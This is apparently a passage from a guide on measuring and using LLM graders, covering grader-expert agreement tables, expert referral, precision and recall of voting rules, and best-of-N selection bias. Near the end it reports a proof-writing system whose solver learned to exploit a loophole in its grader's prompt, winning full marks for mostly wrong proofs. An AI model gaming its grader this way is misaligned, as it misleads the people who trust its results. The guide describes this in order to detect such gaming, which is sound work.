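| Grader's score | Outputs | Expert's average | Share that the expert scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.1 | 0% |
| 2 | 13 | 1.9 | 0% |
| 3 | 28 | 2.6 | 11% |
| 4 | 37 | 3.5 | 49% |
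| 5 | 15 | 4.7 | 93% |

Outputs that this grader scores 4 get an average of 3.5 from the expert, and a 4 is almost useless for predicting whether an output would pass. A 5 is much more reliable. These figures apply only to work with a similar mix of quality. They are also rough, since the 49% comes from 37 outputs and could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 65%.

### Sending uncertain items to experts

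The table also shows that expert review is most useful for outputs the grader scored 4. At a pass mark of 4, the grader and the expert disagree on 23 of the 100 outputs. If an expert reviewed the 37 outputs that the grader scored 4, only 4 disagreements would remain, compared with about 14 or 15 if the expert reviewed 37 outputs at random. Adding the 28 outputs that the grader scored 3 would remove three of the remaining four disagreements, but the expert would then have to review 65 outputs.

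Another approach is to refer items to human raters when the grader reports low confidence. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier grading systems that do this, using answers that people have already scored to set the confidence threshold. This approach works only if the grader reports lower confidence when its scores are wrong.

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested this with seven open models on three sets of student answers in chemistry, general science and electronics. The models decided whether each answer satisfied a rubric item. The researchers measured each model's confidence by asking it to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, by running it five times and counting how often it gave the same verdict, and by reading the probability it assigned to "yes" or "no".

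Asking the model to state its confidence worked best. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.229 for the five runs and 0.235 for the probabilities. But confidence can match accuracy overall without separating right verdicts from wrong ones. A grader that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence matches perfectly, but its confidence cannot be used to choose which verdicts to check.

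The measure that matters for referral is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means confidence is uninformative. For the model with the best-matched confidence, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure averaged 66.8%. One problem is that the models were nearly always confident, so a threshold of 0.8 would lead to very few referrals. Of the stated confidences and probabilities together, 86% were above 0.8, and all five runs gave the same verdict in 89.5% of cases.

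The saving in expert work was small. If users accepted an error rate of at most 5%, GPT-OSS-120B could handle 11.5% of the general science answers without review, and the best result for any model was 19.5%. All seven are open models that are no longer among the strongest, and newer graders may judge their own reliability better. Until someone measures that for a particular grader, choosing which answers to send to experts by borderline scores is safer than choosing by the grader's stated confidence.

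Referral alone doesn't catch the errors that a grader makes confidently, so experts also need to score a random sample of the items that weren't referred. That sample also keeps the corrected average valid. In the example, the grader's bias is +0.51 on the outputs it scored 4, so a developer who measured bias only on those outputs would subtract too much from the rest. A developer can avoid this by using the expert's scores for the referred items and correcting the remaining scores with the random sample.

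### Pass marks and votes

When a score decides whether work passes, the useful measures are precision, the share of passed work that deserves to pass, and recall, the share of deserving work that passes. With a pass mark of 4 for both, the example's grader passes 52 outputs and the expert would pass 32 of those. The grader's precision is therefore 62%, and its recall is 91%. Raising the grader's pass mark to 5 while keeping the expert's at 4 increases precision to 93% but lowers recall to 40%.

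Voting offers a similar choice. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* used three inexpensive open models, each given a reference solution, to grade the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. A proof passed if it scored 6 or 7. The counts in the table are calculated from the study's rates.

| Rule | Proofs passed | Wrong passes | Wrong rejections | Precision | Recall | Same decision as humans |
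|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models must pass the proof | 310 | 45 | 76 | 0.855 | 0.777 | 87.9% |
| Two of the three must pass it | 418 | 107 | 30 | 0.744 | 0.912 | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash alone | 340 | 63 | 64 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 87.3% |
| Fail every proof | 0 | 0 | 341 | undefined | 0 | 65.9% |

A rule that fails every proof would agree with the human decision on 65.9% of them, because people failed about two thirds. All the actual rules do far better, but their agreement rates are too close to rank them. The unanimous rule only tied with the other voting rules on 600 proofs not used in choosing it, contrary to the study's prediction that it would do best. Unanimity still gave higher precision and a majority vote higher recall, both on these proofs and on ProofBench.

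Switching from a majority vote to unanimity avoids 62 wrong passes but adds 46 wrong rejections. A majority vote is therefore better only if a wrong rejection is at least a third more harmful than a wrong pass.

Precision also falls when less of the work is good, so a developer who filters mostly bad work cannot rely on precision measured on a balanced benchmark. If only 10% of the proofs deserved to pass and the models made errors at the same rates, precision would drop to about 56% under the unanimous rule and 38% under the majority vote.

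On a sample of 200 proofs, the cheap models matched more expensive ones on pass-or-fail decisions without voting. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human graders on 87.5% of the proofs, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, at about a hundredth of the cost. But Opus ranked the proofs more like the human graders did, with a correlation of 0.715 compared with 0.623 for GPT-OSS-120B. The cheap model is therefore a reasonable choice for pass-or-fail grading, but less so for scores that have to distinguish degrees of quality.

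A grader that agrees less often with human graders can still be better at deciding when to accept work. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* compares two versions of a strict grader that decides when an AI system should stop revising a proof. The stricter version put only 28.1% of the IMO-GradingBench proofs in the same category as human graders did, compared with 49.8% for the other version. But it passed only 17.2% of the bad proofs, compared with 26.9%, and the system wrote better proofs when using it. A wrong rejection only leads to another round of revision, whereas a wrong pass ends the work with a faulty proof.

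### Choosing the best of many candidates

Many systems generate several answers to the same question and keep the one the grader scores highest. This favours answers that the grader overrates, because an answer can get the highest score by being good, by being overrated, or both.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the candidates' quality and the grader's random errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest-scored of 16 candidates will score about 2.5 points above average, but half of that lead will be grading error, so its true quality will be only about 1.25 points above average. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, from about 0.7 points with four to about 1.25 points with 16.

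Choosing by score still helps in this model. The best of the 16 candidates would be about 1.8 points above average, and picking the one with the highest score captures about 70% of that gain. That share equals the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same question. A correlation calculated over many questions can be much higher, because grader scores and expert ratings may agree on which questions produced good answers but not on which answer to each question is best.

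*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as the grader of four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored answer achieved only 21% of the possible gain over a random choice and found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

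Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 directly which was better raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. The 61% figure somewhat overstates the benefit because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Direct comparison also did not help consistently when there were four candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) likewise found that graders of AI research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound record from a larger group than at comparing two records, though guessing is also less accurate in a larger group.

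A grader with good reference material can do much better. In Ma and colleagues' best-of-16 test on olympiad proofs, the proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a binary grader's choices and 4.62 for the experts' choices. ProofGrader thus closed 78% of the gap between the binary grader and the experts.

ProofGrader also did better than two methods that compared the proofs in pairs, including a full tournament with 120 comparisons per problem. This doesn't contradict Landesberg's results, because ProofGrader had a marking scheme for each problem, while GPT-5 scored chat answers without one. The test shows what a grader can achieve on problems that already have a reference solution. It is weaker evidence about new problems, where choosing the best proof would be most useful. When Ma and colleagues removed the reference solution and marking scheme, the grader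 chose much worse proofs.

Repeated revision is even more likely than a single choice to end in a wrong answer that the grader accepts, because the system keeps changing its answer until the grader has no more objections. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* describes an earlier proof-writing system whose internal grader gave full marks, five times in a row, to solutions for 28 of 30 hard problems, though most of the solutions were completely wrong. The paper traces this to a loophole in the grader's prompt that the solver had learned to exploit. More runs of the same grader could not have caught the problem, since all five had already given full marks.

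The paper recommends treating a gap between automatic and expert scores as a possible sign that a system has learned to satisfy the grader instead of solving the problem. The paper's own system showed no sign of this fault, since its automatic scores stayed close to those of blind expert graders. This check has to use the final, selected answers, because a grader may be accurate on ordinary answers but wrong about those that survived many rounds of its own criticism.

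Developers face the same risk when they try many versions of a grader and keep the one with the smallest error. In the case that Wahi describes, the software recorded a 3 whenever a code grader returned no score, which made a grader with no rubric look like an improvement. The original grader was already less accurate than giving every item a 3, so a comparison with a constant guess would have exposed the problems with both versions. Wahi's later system runs fixed mechanical checks on every proposed change, and a language model's approval cannot override them.

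Correcting for bias would not have revealed the fault. If a program gave all 2,100 outputs in the example a 3, the corrected average would still be 3.05, because the correction would restore the expert's average for the 100 outputs the expert rated. The standard error would be 0.12, the same as without a grader. A corrected average no more precise than the expert ratings alone is therefore a sign that the grader is contributing nothing.
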